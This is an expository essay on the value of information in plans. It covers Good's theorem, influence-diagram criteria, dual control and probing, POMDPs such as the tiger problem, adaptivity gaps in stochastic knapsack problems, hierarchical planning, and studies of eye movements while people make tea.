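The claim that most good plans contain an information step depends partly on what kinds of choices those plans involve. When a plan comes down to a choice between two options, even a lot of evidence may leave the choice unchanged. However, many plans also involve quantities, such as how much food to buy or how early to leave, and even weak evidence usually justifies a small change to these. That change may still be worth less than the effort of getting the evidence.

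The theorem is about averages, so even evidence from a perfectly reliable source can lead an agent to a worse outcome. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 to him, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so he plans to stay in. Then he learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes out, but it's windy and he gets 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea, since doing so had an expected utility of about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in without finding out.

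### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs premises about the agent and about the observation. There are five of them:

1. *Expected utility.* The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, both before and after the observation.
2. *Bayesian updating that the agent trusts.* The agent will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it is certain in advance that it will do so and will then act on the result.
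3. *No cost.* The observation takes no time, money, attention or anything else that the agent values.
4. *No side effects.* Making the observation alters neither the world, nor the agent's options, nor what others do.
5. *No preference about knowing as such.* The agent doesn't mind whether it knows something, apart from the effect on its choice.

In the proof, premise 1 allows the agent to take the maximum in both formulas. Savage's version of expected utility theory, which Good used, also assumes that the agent's action does not affect the state of the world, and the theorem fails in some rival theories. Premises 3 to 5 justify using the same probabilities P(s) and utilities U(a, s) whether or not the agent looks.

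Skyrms illustrates premise 4 with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to check that it's dry, so it can't be used when it's needed.

The second premise is easy to overlook because it is about the agent's opinion of its own future self. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes his captor is about to put a worm into his brain, and that the worm will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner shouldn't want to see the experiment, however good his reasoning is now. Skyrms also imagines a compulsive loser who would draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the worst action available.

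Trust of this kind can replace much of the rest of premise 2. Skyrms states it as a condition on probabilities. If the visitor supposes that she will later give the left door a probability of 0.86, then on that supposition she should give it 0.86 now. He shows that an agent who meets this condition, and who will act on its later beliefs, can expect to do at least as well by waiting for them as by acting now, whatever changes its beliefs and even if it learns nothing for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) gives the same result for uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the arrow in bad light. Skyrms applies the idea even to an agent that makes no outside observation and simply thinks for a while. Pausing to think can therefore be an information step, although in practice the time it takes counts against it.

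The possible observations must also exclude one another, so that the agent always ends up with exactly one of them, and each must include everything the agent would learn in that case. Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, points out that the second condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. Someone who finds out where the exit is also learns that she now knows where it is. This extra knowledge makes no difference to the visitor, but it can matter to agents who break premise 5.

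### Which variables can be worth observing

The formula gives the value of an observation to an agent that already has all the probabilities and utilities. Often one knows only roughly what affects what, and an *influence diagram* helps in such cases. It is a graph whose nodes are chance variables, decisions and utilities. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the variable at the start of the arrow when it decides. Any other arrow normally means that the first node directly affects the second.

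The diagram for the doors has four nodes. The position of the exit affects both the arrow on the sign and the visitor's utility, and her choice of door also affects her utility. If she reads the sign, the diagram also has an arrow from the sign to her choice.

Everitt and colleagues call an observation *material* if deleting its arrow into the decision would lower the best expected utility the agent can reach. To test whether a variable the agent doesn't observe would be worth observing, they add an arrow from it to the decision and check whether it is material. They can do this only for variables the decision doesn't affect, since the agent would otherwise have to see the result of its choice before making it.

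They prove a criterion that needs only the graph and applies to problems with one decision. In words, a variable can be worth observing if and only if it is connected to some utility that the decision affects, and stays connected once the agent takes account of its decision and everything else it observes. "Connected" has an exact meaning here. Two variables are connected if there is an unblocked path between them, and whether a path is blocked depends on the nodes along it:

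- If A affects B and B affects C, knowing B blocks the path from A to C.
- If B affects both A and C, knowing B also blocks the path between A and C.
- If A and C both affect B, the path between A and C is blocked unless one knows B or something that B affects.

The sign meets this criterion. The position of the exit affects both the arrow and the visitor's utility, and she doesn't know the position, so the path from the sign to her utility is open. If the guard has already told her where the exit is, the path is blocked and the sign can't be worth anything, however reliable it is. The weather outside fails the criterion for a different reason. She may care a great deal whether it's raining, but her choice of door doesn't affect the part of her utility that depends on the weather.

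The rule about common effects also implies that an observation can become relevant because of what else the agent knows. Suppose the arrow is wrong exactly when a prankster has turned the sign round, which happens one time in five, regardless of where the exit is. Knowing whether he has turned it is worth 2 to a visitor who can see the sign, because she can then work out from the arrow exactly where the exit is, but it is useless to a visitor who can't see the sign.

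Removing one piece of information can make another worth observing. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict new students' grades so that it can decide whom to admit. A student's race affects which high school they attended, which affects the quality of their education and therefore their grade. Gender affects none of these, so it isn't worth observing. Race isn't worth observing either as long as the model has the name of the school, because race affects the grade only through the school. If the university removes the school from the inputs to stop predictions from depending on race, race becomes worth observing.

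The criterion shows only whether a variable can be worth observing. The diagram for the doors is the same whether the visitor's prior is 0.6 or 0.9, but the sign is worth 2 in one case and nothing in the other. A variable that fails the test is worthless under any probabilities and utilities that fit the graph, while one that passes is valuable under at least some of them. Everitt and colleagues prove the second claim by constructing such probabilities and utilities, and the simplest construction is like a coin toss. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, describe a decision-maker who gets a reward of 1 for calling a coin correctly. Seeing the coin first raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so the observation is worth 0.5.

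Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It can't show which of two useful observations is worth more, and drawing the graph requires already knowing the causal relationships. It is most useful for ruling out observations that could never help, so that an agent doesn't have to consider them.

### More than one decision

Most plans involve several decisions, and an observation can be useful at one decision only because of how it affects another. Suppose a scout goes ahead, looks at a sign, and reports to a leader who will choose a door. If the leader can see the sign herself, she doesn't need the report, so the scout has no reason to look at the sign.

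van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the criterion to cases like this. One deletes an arrow that can't carry useful information, checks whether this has made another arrow useless, and continues until there are none left to delete. A chance variable can be worth observing for a given decision exactly when its arrow into that decision survives. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen had proposed the test in 2000 and proved that it never deletes a useful arrow. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it also finds every arrow that the graph alone shows to be useless.

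Their result holds for *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can always work out its best choice without knowing the rules it followed at earlier decisions. An agent that remembers all its past observations and choices always meets this condition, but a forgetful one may not. Suppose the visitor sees the sign in the entrance hall and knows she will forget it before she reaches the doors. She can write an L or an R on her hand. At the doors the letter is worth reading, even though it directly records only her earlier decision about what to write. Carey and colleagues analyse a graph of this form that earlier methods could not resolve, and show that observing the earlier decision can be valuable. They prove the same for a wide class of such graphs. They leave open whether the most powerful known test for forgetful agents, by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim, finds every useless observation.

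The graph alone gives no limit on how much an observation might be worth. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the largest factor by which extra information could multiply an agent's expected payoff, for any non-negative payoffs. In the paper's example, a buyer is deciding whether to buy a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a perfect inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff.

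The same limit applies to the doors. With a prior of 0.6 and a payoff of 10 behind either door, certainty multiplies the visitor's expected utility by 10 / 6, or about 1.7. If the exit were worth 15 to her when it was on the right, each door would have an expected utility of 6, and certainty would double this to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. No other payoffs would increase it by a larger factor, because a fully informed visitor's expected utility is at most the sum of the expected utilities of always going left and always going right. Neither of these is more than she gets by choosing without information. By the same reasoning, information can multiply the expected payoff of a single choice among *n* actions by at most *n*.

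For plans with several stages, Berker and colleagues prove that the largest factor by which perfect information could help an agent that forgets nothing is always a whole number. Deciding whether that number reaches a given threshold is *NP-complete* in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The problem becomes manageable when, at each decision, the agent has only a few situations it can't tell apart.

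## Plans that act in order to observe

The visitor between the two doors only had to look up at a sign, but some facts can't be observed until someone acts to reveal them. A hotel guest can't see which way an unmarked shower tap turns for hot, but she can find out by turning it slightly. Her plan for a comfortable shower may therefore include an action she takes mainly to learn something.

### Three ways to use new data

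The guest could go about it in any of these ways:

- *A fixed plan*: she decides in advance where to set the tap and leaves it there, however the water feels.
- *Replanning*: she sets the tap where she thinks best, feels the water, and decides again whenever it feels wrong.
- *Probing*: she also makes some turns in order to learn from them, such as a quick turn to the left before she steps in.

The distinction comes from control theory, the engineering of steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Engineers call a fixed plan *open-loop*. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls replanning *feedback* control and reserves *closed-loop* for controllers that can probe, though he notes that engineers often used the two terms interchangeably. A feedback controller uses every measurement it has received, but ignores future measurements when it chooses its next action. A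 closed-loop controller also has a description of those future measurements and how noisy they will be, so it can work out how an action now would change what it learns later.

Model-predictive control, common in chemical plants, is in its standard form a kind of replanning. At each step, a computer uses its current estimate to work out the best sequence of actions, carries out only the first, takes a new measurement, and starts again. Tse describes a scheme of this form and classes it as feedback. Such a controller learns only as a side effect of actions chosen for other reasons.

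The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum introduced *dual control* in 1960. He pointed out that an action can both move a system towards its target and reduce uncertainty about the system. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) say that an action has a *dual effect* if it influences the controller's future uncertainty as well as what happens to the system. When actions have this effect, a closed-loop controller can learn actively, while a feedback controller can only learn passively.

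An agent that replans may never act in order to learn, since data can reach it anyway. This affects the claim that most good plans include a step for gathering information. Kokotajlo's advice to plan again soon with new data applies both to a walker who looks up to find the doorknob and to one who happens to notice it. So even if capable agents constantly revise their plans, that is not yet evidence that they act in order to learn.

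### Caution and probing

When a controller doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the system, caution favours small actions, because a large one could have a large unwanted effect, but probing favours larger ones, because their effects are easier to see. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, solved two simple problems and concluded that a good control rule may need one term for caution and another for probing.

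Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, compared the two in a system that runs for two periods. One of their seven cases fits the shower well. Let x be the difference between the water temperature and a comfortable one, u the distance the guest turns the tap, and b the unknown effect of a turn. In each period,

new x = 0.7 × old x + b × u + 3.5 + noise

The value of b has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5, so a turn to the left is as likely to heat the water as to cool it. The cost is half the sum of x² and 0.2u² over the two periods.

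A controller that replaces b with its best estimate, 0, calculates that turning the tap does nothing, and leaves it alone. The temperature in the next period then gives no information about b, so the estimate stays at 0 and the controller leaves the tap alone again. Three more sophisticated methods in the comparison did the same. Their average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 24.10. The best first action was a turn of 1.67 in either direction, with an average cost of 17.60. This turn adds about 1 to the expected cost of the first period, since it may well go the wrong way, but reduces the expected cost of the second by about 7.5, because the controller then has some idea of what the tap does. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own probing method turned the tap by 2.40, which was too far, but still brought the average cost down to 18.70.

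In the other six cases, the controller had some information from the start about which way its action would work. It therefore had a reason to act apart from learning about b, and acting taught it about b as well. A replanning method that never probed on purpose came within 5% of the lowest possible cost in all six. In five of them, the best first action was smaller than the one a controller would take if it treated its estimate of b as exact. Bar-Shalom and Tse think replanning did so well partly because two periods leave little time to use what the controller learns.

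Tse's simulations lasted longer and favoured probing more clearly. The controller had to bring one variable to a target value by the end of the run, in a system with six unknown parameters. Over 20 runs, a controller that kept updating its estimates but always treated them as exact had an average loss of 114. A probing controller had an average loss of 14, not far above the 6 achievable when the parameters were known. The probing controller put more than twice as much energy into its actions before the final step, because it was testing the system early on. It also took 45 seconds of computation per run, compared with 6 for the other controller.

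Tse then set a harder task, in which three variables had to reach their targets together. The probing controller's average cost rose to 28, as expected, but the non-probing controller's fell from 114 to 104. The harder task had forced the non-probing controller to act more vigorously, and it had learned more by accident. With only 20 runs and widely varying costs, the fall could be chance, but Tse's measurements show that the controller's estimates did improve faster on the harder task. An agent that has to act a lot to reach its goal may learn most of what it needs without trying to.

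### Actions that require knowledge

The guest can turn the tap without knowing what it does, but other actions require the agent to know something first. Suppose a cyclist wants to open a three-digit combination lock. She is physically able to dial any of the thousand numbers, including the one that opens the lock, but she can't follow the instruction "dial the right number" until she knows which number it is.

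Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, observes that most AI planning research had assumed that the agent knows everything relevant. Without that assumption, he argues, an agent must check whether it has the information to carry out a plan as well as whether the physical prerequisites are in place. If it lacks the information, getting it becomes part of the plan. This supports the claim about information steps in a different way from decision theory. The visitor could have chosen between the two doors without the information that improves the choice, but the cyclist needs a piece of information to carry out the plan, much as the lock itself is needed.

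The cyclist can still make a complete plan before she knows the number, such as "find the card with the number on it, then dial that number". This is a *conditional plan*, in which later actions depend on earlier observations. The walker with the phone also has a conditional plan.

A plan rarely needs as much knowledge as the example suggests. It needs enough to make acting worthwhile, which is often less than certainty. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that someone who is fairly sure of a combination might try it before looking for anything more precise. Suppose the cyclist is 90% sure of the number, dialling takes five seconds, and phoning a friend who knows it takes two minutes. Phoning first takes 125 seconds in total, while trying her own number first and phoning only if it fails takes about 18 seconds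 on average. Even with no idea of the number, she could try all thousand in at most 83 minutes. Each failed attempt is, in a sense, an observation, since it rules out one number.

### Planning over belief states

Kaelbling and colleagues wanted a single method for deciding when to act and when to look. Their first example is a robot navigating an office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels sometimes slip, and many corridors look alike. It may calculate that it is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Sometimes it does best to set off as if it were in its most likely location, but sometimes it should first look for a sign on the wall.

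Their model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world
- a set of actions
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another
- the reward for each action in each state
- a set of possible observations, with the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to

"Partially observable" means that the agent sees only the observations and not the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent therefore keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability b(s) to each state s. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates that belief state by Bayes' rule:

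b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the others look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At the start, the robot gives each of the three ordinary squares a probability of 1/3. It tries to move east and doesn't see the goal. The probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries to move east again, doesn't see the goal, and the probabilities become about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Just by trying to move and not seeing the goal, the robot has learned that it probably started in square 4 and has been pushing against the end wall, so it has good reason to turn back.

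The example shows why the model has no separate category for actions that gather information. Nearly every action both changes the world and gives the agent some evidence. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and driving into a wall shows the robot that it has reached a dead end. In the POMDP, the value of any action is the total reward it leads to, including reward that comes from being better informed later.

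A correctly updated belief state also contains everything about past actions and observations that could help an agent choose better. One can therefore treat belief states as the positions in a larger planning problem. Reading a sign is one of the moves in that problem, and it changes what the robot believes without changing where it is.

Planning of this kind is much harder than planning a fixed sequence. Kaelbling and colleagues represent a conditional plan as a *policy tree*, which gives a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, and so on. With three actions and two observations, there are 81 fixed four-step sequences but 3¹⁵ policy trees of that depth, or more than 14 million. Most trees, however, are not the best choice for any belief state and can be discarded. In the problem described next, only 5 of the 27 two-step trees remain.

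### The tiger problem

An agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one, with equal probability for each door, and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and tells it the correct side 85% of the time. Kaelbling and colleagues let the game repeat, but a single round that ends when the agent opens a door is simpler to calculate.

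Opening a door at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Suppose instead that the agent listens until one side leads by k reports and then opens the other door. Opposite reports cancel out in Bayes' rule, so only the lead matters, and the probability of opening the right door is

P = 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ)

Each report moves the lead towards the true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, and the final lead averages k(2P − 1) in that direction. So the agent needs N = k(2P − 1) / 0.7 reports on average. The plan's expected value is 10P − 100(1 − P) − N.

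| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Average number of reports | Expected value of opening | Expected value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −45.0 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 1.0 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

The best plan is to wait for a lead of three. Most of its steps are listening, which never earns anything directly. Going on from a lead of two to a lead of three takes about 1.6 more reports on average and adds 2.7 to the value of opening a door. Waiting for a fourth would take about 1.5 more and add only 0.5. In fact, at a lead of three, even complete certainty would add only 0.6, so a further report can't be worth its cost of 1. (When to stop looking is a subject with a theory of its own.)

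An agent that considered only one report at a time would do far worse. After the first report, it has a lead of one. A second report would either raise the lead to two or return it to zero, and neither result would give the agent a reason to prefer the other door. The second report therefore has no value on its own, just as each of the two signs was useless to the visitor without the other. The agent would open a door after the first report, with an expected value of −7.5. The second report is worth getting only as part of a plan that allows for a third and a fourth.

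In the repeated game, the tiger goes behind a random door after each opening, and later rewards count for slightly less. The best policy is to open a door at a lead of two. More listening would make each opening safer but delay the next round. Counting the opening as a step, a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step and a lead of three about 0.98. If each report is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five. The agent can follow either policy by keeping count of the lead, without calculating any probabilities while it plays.

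In the same game, the agent sometimes listens for a reason other than learning. If it has only one step left and no idea where the tiger is, its best action is to listen, because listening loses 1 while opening a door loses 45 on average. The report comes too late to use, so the agent listens only to avoid opening a door. An observer who counted every act of listening as information gathering would misclassify this one.

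### An exact exception

In one important class of problems, no action is worth taking for its information. Suppose a pilot is trying to hold a submarine at a target depth:

- new depth = old depth + the pilot's adjustment + random current
- gauge reading = depth + random error

Suppose the pilot's estimate of the old depth has a variance of 4 and the current adds 1. The adjustment adds nothing, because the pilot knows its size and can include it in the estimate, so the variance just before the next reading is 5. If the gauge error also has a variance of 5, combining the estimate with the reading reduces the variance to 5 × 5 / (5 + 5) = 2.5. The result is the same whether the submarine dives two metres or two hundred, because an adjustment shifts the pilot's whole range of likely depths without narrowing it.

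Suppose also that the penalty is the squared distance from the target depth plus the squared adjustment. The expected squared distance is the squared distance of the *estimate* from the target, plus the variance. The pilot can change only the first term, so the best adjustment is the one that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Control theorists call this property *certainty equivalence*.

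The result holds for systems with any number of variables, provided that the equations are linear with known coefficients, the costs are quadratic, and the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed). In Tse's formula for the lowest achievable cost, uncertainty appears only in terms that the controller can't influence. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian if the measurements are linear too.

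Information is still valuable in these problems, because a pilot who ignored the gauge would drift away from the target. But the readings arrive at every step whatever the pilot does, so replanning is already the best possible policy, and changing course to probe for more information would not improve on it.

Small changes to the problem make probing useful again. The equation for the shower is also linear, with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, but it has one unknown coefficient, b, which is enough to make a controller that never probes do badly. How measurements reach the controller also matters. Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues, in *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, study systems in which a sensor sends its reading only when the state meets some condition. Since actions affect the state, they also affect which readings arrive, so the dual effect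 returns. Similarly, a submarine pilot would have a reason to rise if the gauge worked better near the surface.

Bar-Shalom and Tse claimed in 1974 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds for all such costs exactly when actions have no dual effect on the variance. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in half of the proof and constructed a counterexample. In the submarine version of it, the pilot's best estimate is that the boat is exactly on target, and the gauge will show only whether it is above or below. A large dive would make the reading useless, because the gauge would almost certainly show "below". Doing nothing makes the reading as informative as possible, and it is also the certainty-equivalent action. The pilot's actions affect what the pilot learns, but the best action for learning happens to be the best one for staying on target. An agent can therefore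 be able to probe even when its behaviour gives no sign of it.

### How much a plan gains by adapting

The best adaptive plan is never worse than the best fixed one, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) measure how much better it can be by the *adaptivity gap* of a type of problem, which is the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive plan's expected value to the best fixed plan's.

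In their problem, someone puts items into a knapsack one at a time and learns the size of each only on putting it in. The first item that doesn't fit is worth nothing and ends the process. Jobs of uncertain length before a deadline have the same structure. Scaled to one hour on a machine, one of their examples has three jobs, each worth 1 if it finishes in time:

- Job A takes 12 or 36 minutes, with equal probability.
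- Job B takes 48 minutes.
- Job C takes 24 or 54 minutes, with equal probability.

The best fixed order is A and then B. Both finish if A is short, so the expected value is 1.5. An adaptive plan also starts with A, but then chooses B if A took 12 minutes and C if it took 36. Its expected value is 1.75. Any plan that starts with B or C is worth at most 1.5, even if it adapts afterwards. The adaptive plan does better because A is useful work that also provides information, and doing it first means the result can still affect the choice of the next job.

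Dean and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 4, meaning that some fixed order achieves at least a quarter of the expected value of the best adaptive plan, however many items there are and whatever the probabilities of their sizes. Their worst example had a ratio close to 1.25. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives examples with ratios up to about 1.37, so the true gap is between about 1.37 and 4.

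Barak and Talgam-Cohen mainly study a riskier version, in which an item that doesn't fit destroys the value of everything already packed. They compare it to a drone that collects samples on a limited battery and loses them all if the battery runs out. For this version, the gap is between 2 and 8.47. They also show that checking the remaining space just once can multiply the expected value of the best fixed plan by up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. In some cases, though, a plan with unlimited checks is worth at least 1.18 times as much as the best plan with one.

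These bounds depend on the structure of the problem. *Adaptivity and Approximation for Stochastic Packing Problems*, also by Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, considers items that use up several resources at once. According to an abstract Microsoft published for a talk on this work, when each item uses either one unit of a resource or none, the gap can be as large as √d for d resources, so no single constant bounds it for every d.

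In the knapsack problem, a fixed plan does fairly well because each item that fits adds its own value, whatever happens to the others. Opening the cyclist's lock, however, depends entirely on a single unknown number. If she has only one attempt, a fixed plan opens the lock one time in a thousand, while a plan to read the card first opens it every time. If the lock had six digits instead of three, the fixed plan would open it one time in a million.

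## Information steps inside sub-plans, from eye movements to long projects

Once the cyclist decides to read the card before she dials, she has to find it. If it could be in her wallet or a desk drawer, her plan for getting one piece of information needs a smaller plan for getting another, the card's location. Kokotajlo's claim that plans usually involve new data at every timescale, from crossing a room to running a project for years, relies on this sort of nesting.

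### Why the argument applies again

A *sub-goal* is the goal of a sub-plan, such as reaching the right platform in time for a train. The argument from the value of information applies to any agent with some options, some uncertainty and a way of ranking results, whether the agent wants the result for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The formula V₁ − V₀ therefore also works for a sub-plan, provided that U(a, s) now stands for the expected utility of the whole plan if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* at this point. This keeps the agent from pursuing the sub-plan's goal at the expense of the whole plan, as a traveller would if he left his suitcase on the stairs to reach the platform sooner.

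A good sub-plan contains an information step when four things are true:

- The sub-plan leaves the agent more than one option.
- The agent could learn something that would change which option is best.
- Learning it costs less than it is worth.
- The agent won't learn it anyway, without taking a step to do so.

These conditions have many chances to hold in a long project. Suppose a project has 20 sub-plans, and each independently has a 10% chance of meeting all four conditions. The chance that at least one sub-plan contains an information step is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With 50 sub-plans, it is over 99%. Most long plans could therefore contain an information step even if most of their sub-plans contained none. In real projects the chances aren't independent, because someone who has done the same job many times knows most of the details and a newcomer knows few.

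The conditions also prevent the regress that would follow if every sub-plan needed an information step. To read the departures board, a traveller first has to find it, so he looks round the station hall. To look round, he turns his head. Nothing he could learn would change how he does that, so he needs no further information step.

### One journey at four scales

Suppose a man wants to spend a week in June walking, and will travel by train. He meets a different question at each stage:

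| When | What he doesn't know | How he finds out | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months before | Whether the mountain huts will be open | He writes to the keeper | Mountains or coast |
| The evening before | Whether the later train meets the last bus up the valley | He checks the timetables | The 8:00 train or the 10:00 |
| Ten minutes before | Which of two platforms the train leaves from | He reads the departures board | Left or right at the top of the stairs |
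| Half a second before | Which side of the carriage door the handle is on | He looks at the door | Where to put his hand |

With some invented numbers, each step passes the same test:

- *Destination*: Going to the coast would be as bad for him as losing two days' walking. There is a 25% chance that the huts are shut, which would lose him five days in the mountains. Without asking, he should risk the mountains, with an expected loss of 1.25 days. If he asks, he goes to the coast only when the huts are shut, so he loses 0.5 days on average. The answer is worth 0.75 of a day, and the letter takes half an hour.
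- *Train*: The early train costs him two hours' sleep. The later one has a 40% chance of missing the bus, which would mean a six-hour walk. Without the timetables he should take the early train and lose two hours. With them he loses 0.8 hours on average, so five minutes' reading is worth 1.2 hours.
- *Platform*: Both platforms are equally likely, and going to the wrong one wastes four minutes. The board is worth two minutes and takes 20 seconds to read.
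- *Handle*: Both sides are equally likely, and reaching for the wrong one wastes two seconds. A look is worth one second and takes about a third of a second.

The stakes fall from days to seconds, but looking is still worthwhile because the effort it takes also falls. If the man had to write a letter to learn where the handle was, he would try one side instead. So the argument applies at small scales only where small questions are easy to answer. People can move their eyes several times a second, which makes many small questions worth asking. Employees who need a manager's signature for every enquiry will leave more small questions unasked.

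The questions also depend on each other. The bus timetable can't affect what the man does until he has chosen the mountains, and he doesn't need a platform number until he has chosen a train. Each decision makes new questions relevant and lets him forget others. He couldn't sensibly gather all the information at the start, and some of it wouldn't exist yet, because the station announces platforms only shortly before departure.

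### Plans with gaps

A traveller who books his holiday in February without knowing which platform his train will leave from has a *partial plan*. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that human plans are typically partial. People settle on an end and leave the means and details for later, partly because they can't foresee everything and have limited time to deliberate. They settle some things early to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

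On Bratman's account, an intention creates problems for later reasoning. Someone who intends to go to the mountains must work out how to get there, or the plan will fail. The intention also rules out conflicting options, so the traveller doesn't have to reconsider the coast every time he opens a timetable. This helps explain why information steps recur, since each intention a person adopts determines what he will need to find out next. But a gap in a plan doesn't always call for an observation. A traveller who leaves his packing until the last evening may already know what has to go into the suitcase, so he can fill in that part of the plan by thinking alone.

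Computer programs can plan in a similar way. In *hierarchical planning*, a program first makes a short plan out of large steps and then breaks each large step into smaller ones. A program that must choose one of four actions at each of 12 steps has 4¹², or nearly 17 million, sequences to consider. If it can divide the task into three parts of four steps each, it has only 3 × 4⁴ = 768 short sequences to consider. The reduction is this large only if the parts don't interfere with each other.

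Leslie Kaelbling, who had helped develop the planning model with the office robot, later worked with Tomás Lozano-Pérez on robots that move objects. In *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (2011), their robot works out only the next part of its plan in detail, carries it out, and then works out the part after that. For instance, it might choose its grip on a cup only when it is about to pick the cup up. This is somewhat risky because the robot may put the cup where it blocks a cupboard door that it needs to open later. The method suits tasks in which the robot can undo such mistakes.

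Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez extended the method to robots that are uncertain about their surroundings in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning in Belief Space* (2013). A sub-goal can be a condition on the robot's belief state. To put a cup away, the robot has to hold it, and to pick it up, the robot has to be nearly certain of its location to within a small distance. If the robot isn't certain enough, knowing the location also becomes a sub-goal, which may need its own sub-plan, such as moving a box that blocks the view and then looking. The robot plans as if looking will give the result it expects, and replans if it doesn't.

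### Where people look while they make tea

Eye movements are the best test of whether people gather information at the smallest scale. In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) recorded where three people, apparently including Land himself, looked while each made a cup of tea. They had seen the small university kitchen once before, but the kettle, teapot and other things were in new places. Each wore a camera that filmed both the scene and one eye, so the researchers could work out the direction of gaze to within about one degree.

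Making the tea took about four minutes, during which the three people shifted their gaze 401, 412 and 545 times, or about twice a second. Land and colleagues describe the task at five levels. Making tea includes putting the kettle on, which includes filling the kettle, which includes nine acts such as taking off the lid and turning off the tap. The fifth level consists of *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and each of the nine acts involved about five fixations. While someone was dealing with an object, fewer than 5% of fixations were on anything irrelevant.

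The looks came early enough to be useful. On average, people first looked at an object 0.56 seconds before they began to reach for or handle it. They looked to the next object 0.61 seconds before they finished with the current one.

Land and colleagues identified four uses of a fixation:

- *locating* something for later, such as the milk
- *directing* the hand, or an object in the hand, to a particular spot
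- *guiding* two objects together, such as the kettle and its lid
- *checking* some condition, such as whether the kettle is full

In one person's record of filling the kettle and switching it on, Land and colleagues could match 32 of 80 fixations to one of these uses. About 25 more seemed to have similar uses, though the link was less clear. Most of the rest were on parts of objects that the person's current action didn't involve. Across all three records, they could definitely match about a third of fixations on objects. Nearly all the looks were at relevant things, but a smaller share had an identifiable effect on the next action.

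Three people is a small sample, but other studies found similar patterns. In *Visual memory and motor planning in a natural task* (2003), Hayhoe, Shrivastava and colleagues measured eye and hand movements while people made a sandwich. They concluded that much of everyday vision can rely on "just-in-time" information, which people pick up when the task needs it. The delay between looking and acting varies, though. *Coordinating Vision and Action* gives a typical delay of about half a second, but reports different timing for tea and sandwiches. *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* reports that people making tea looked at the kettle or milk an average of 0.18 seconds before touching it, and only 0.08 seconds before when they were also doing a demanding mental task.

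Making tea and making sandwiches are familiar tasks with a customary order. *Just-in-time* covers tasks with no customary order, in which people also have to work out what to do next. People searched the scene early, while preparing an action, and searched more when the task was more complex. The looks that direct and guide the hand came later, just before the action began. One small sub-plan can therefore need two information steps, the first to choose an object and the second to take hold of it.

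These looks can count as steps in a plan even though people are mostly unaware of them, because planning as *P₂B* defines it includes following good rules of thumb, and a person's habits of looking fit that description. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reviews a theory in which people direct their gaze to gain reward and reduce uncertainty. This is close to choosing looks by the value of their information.

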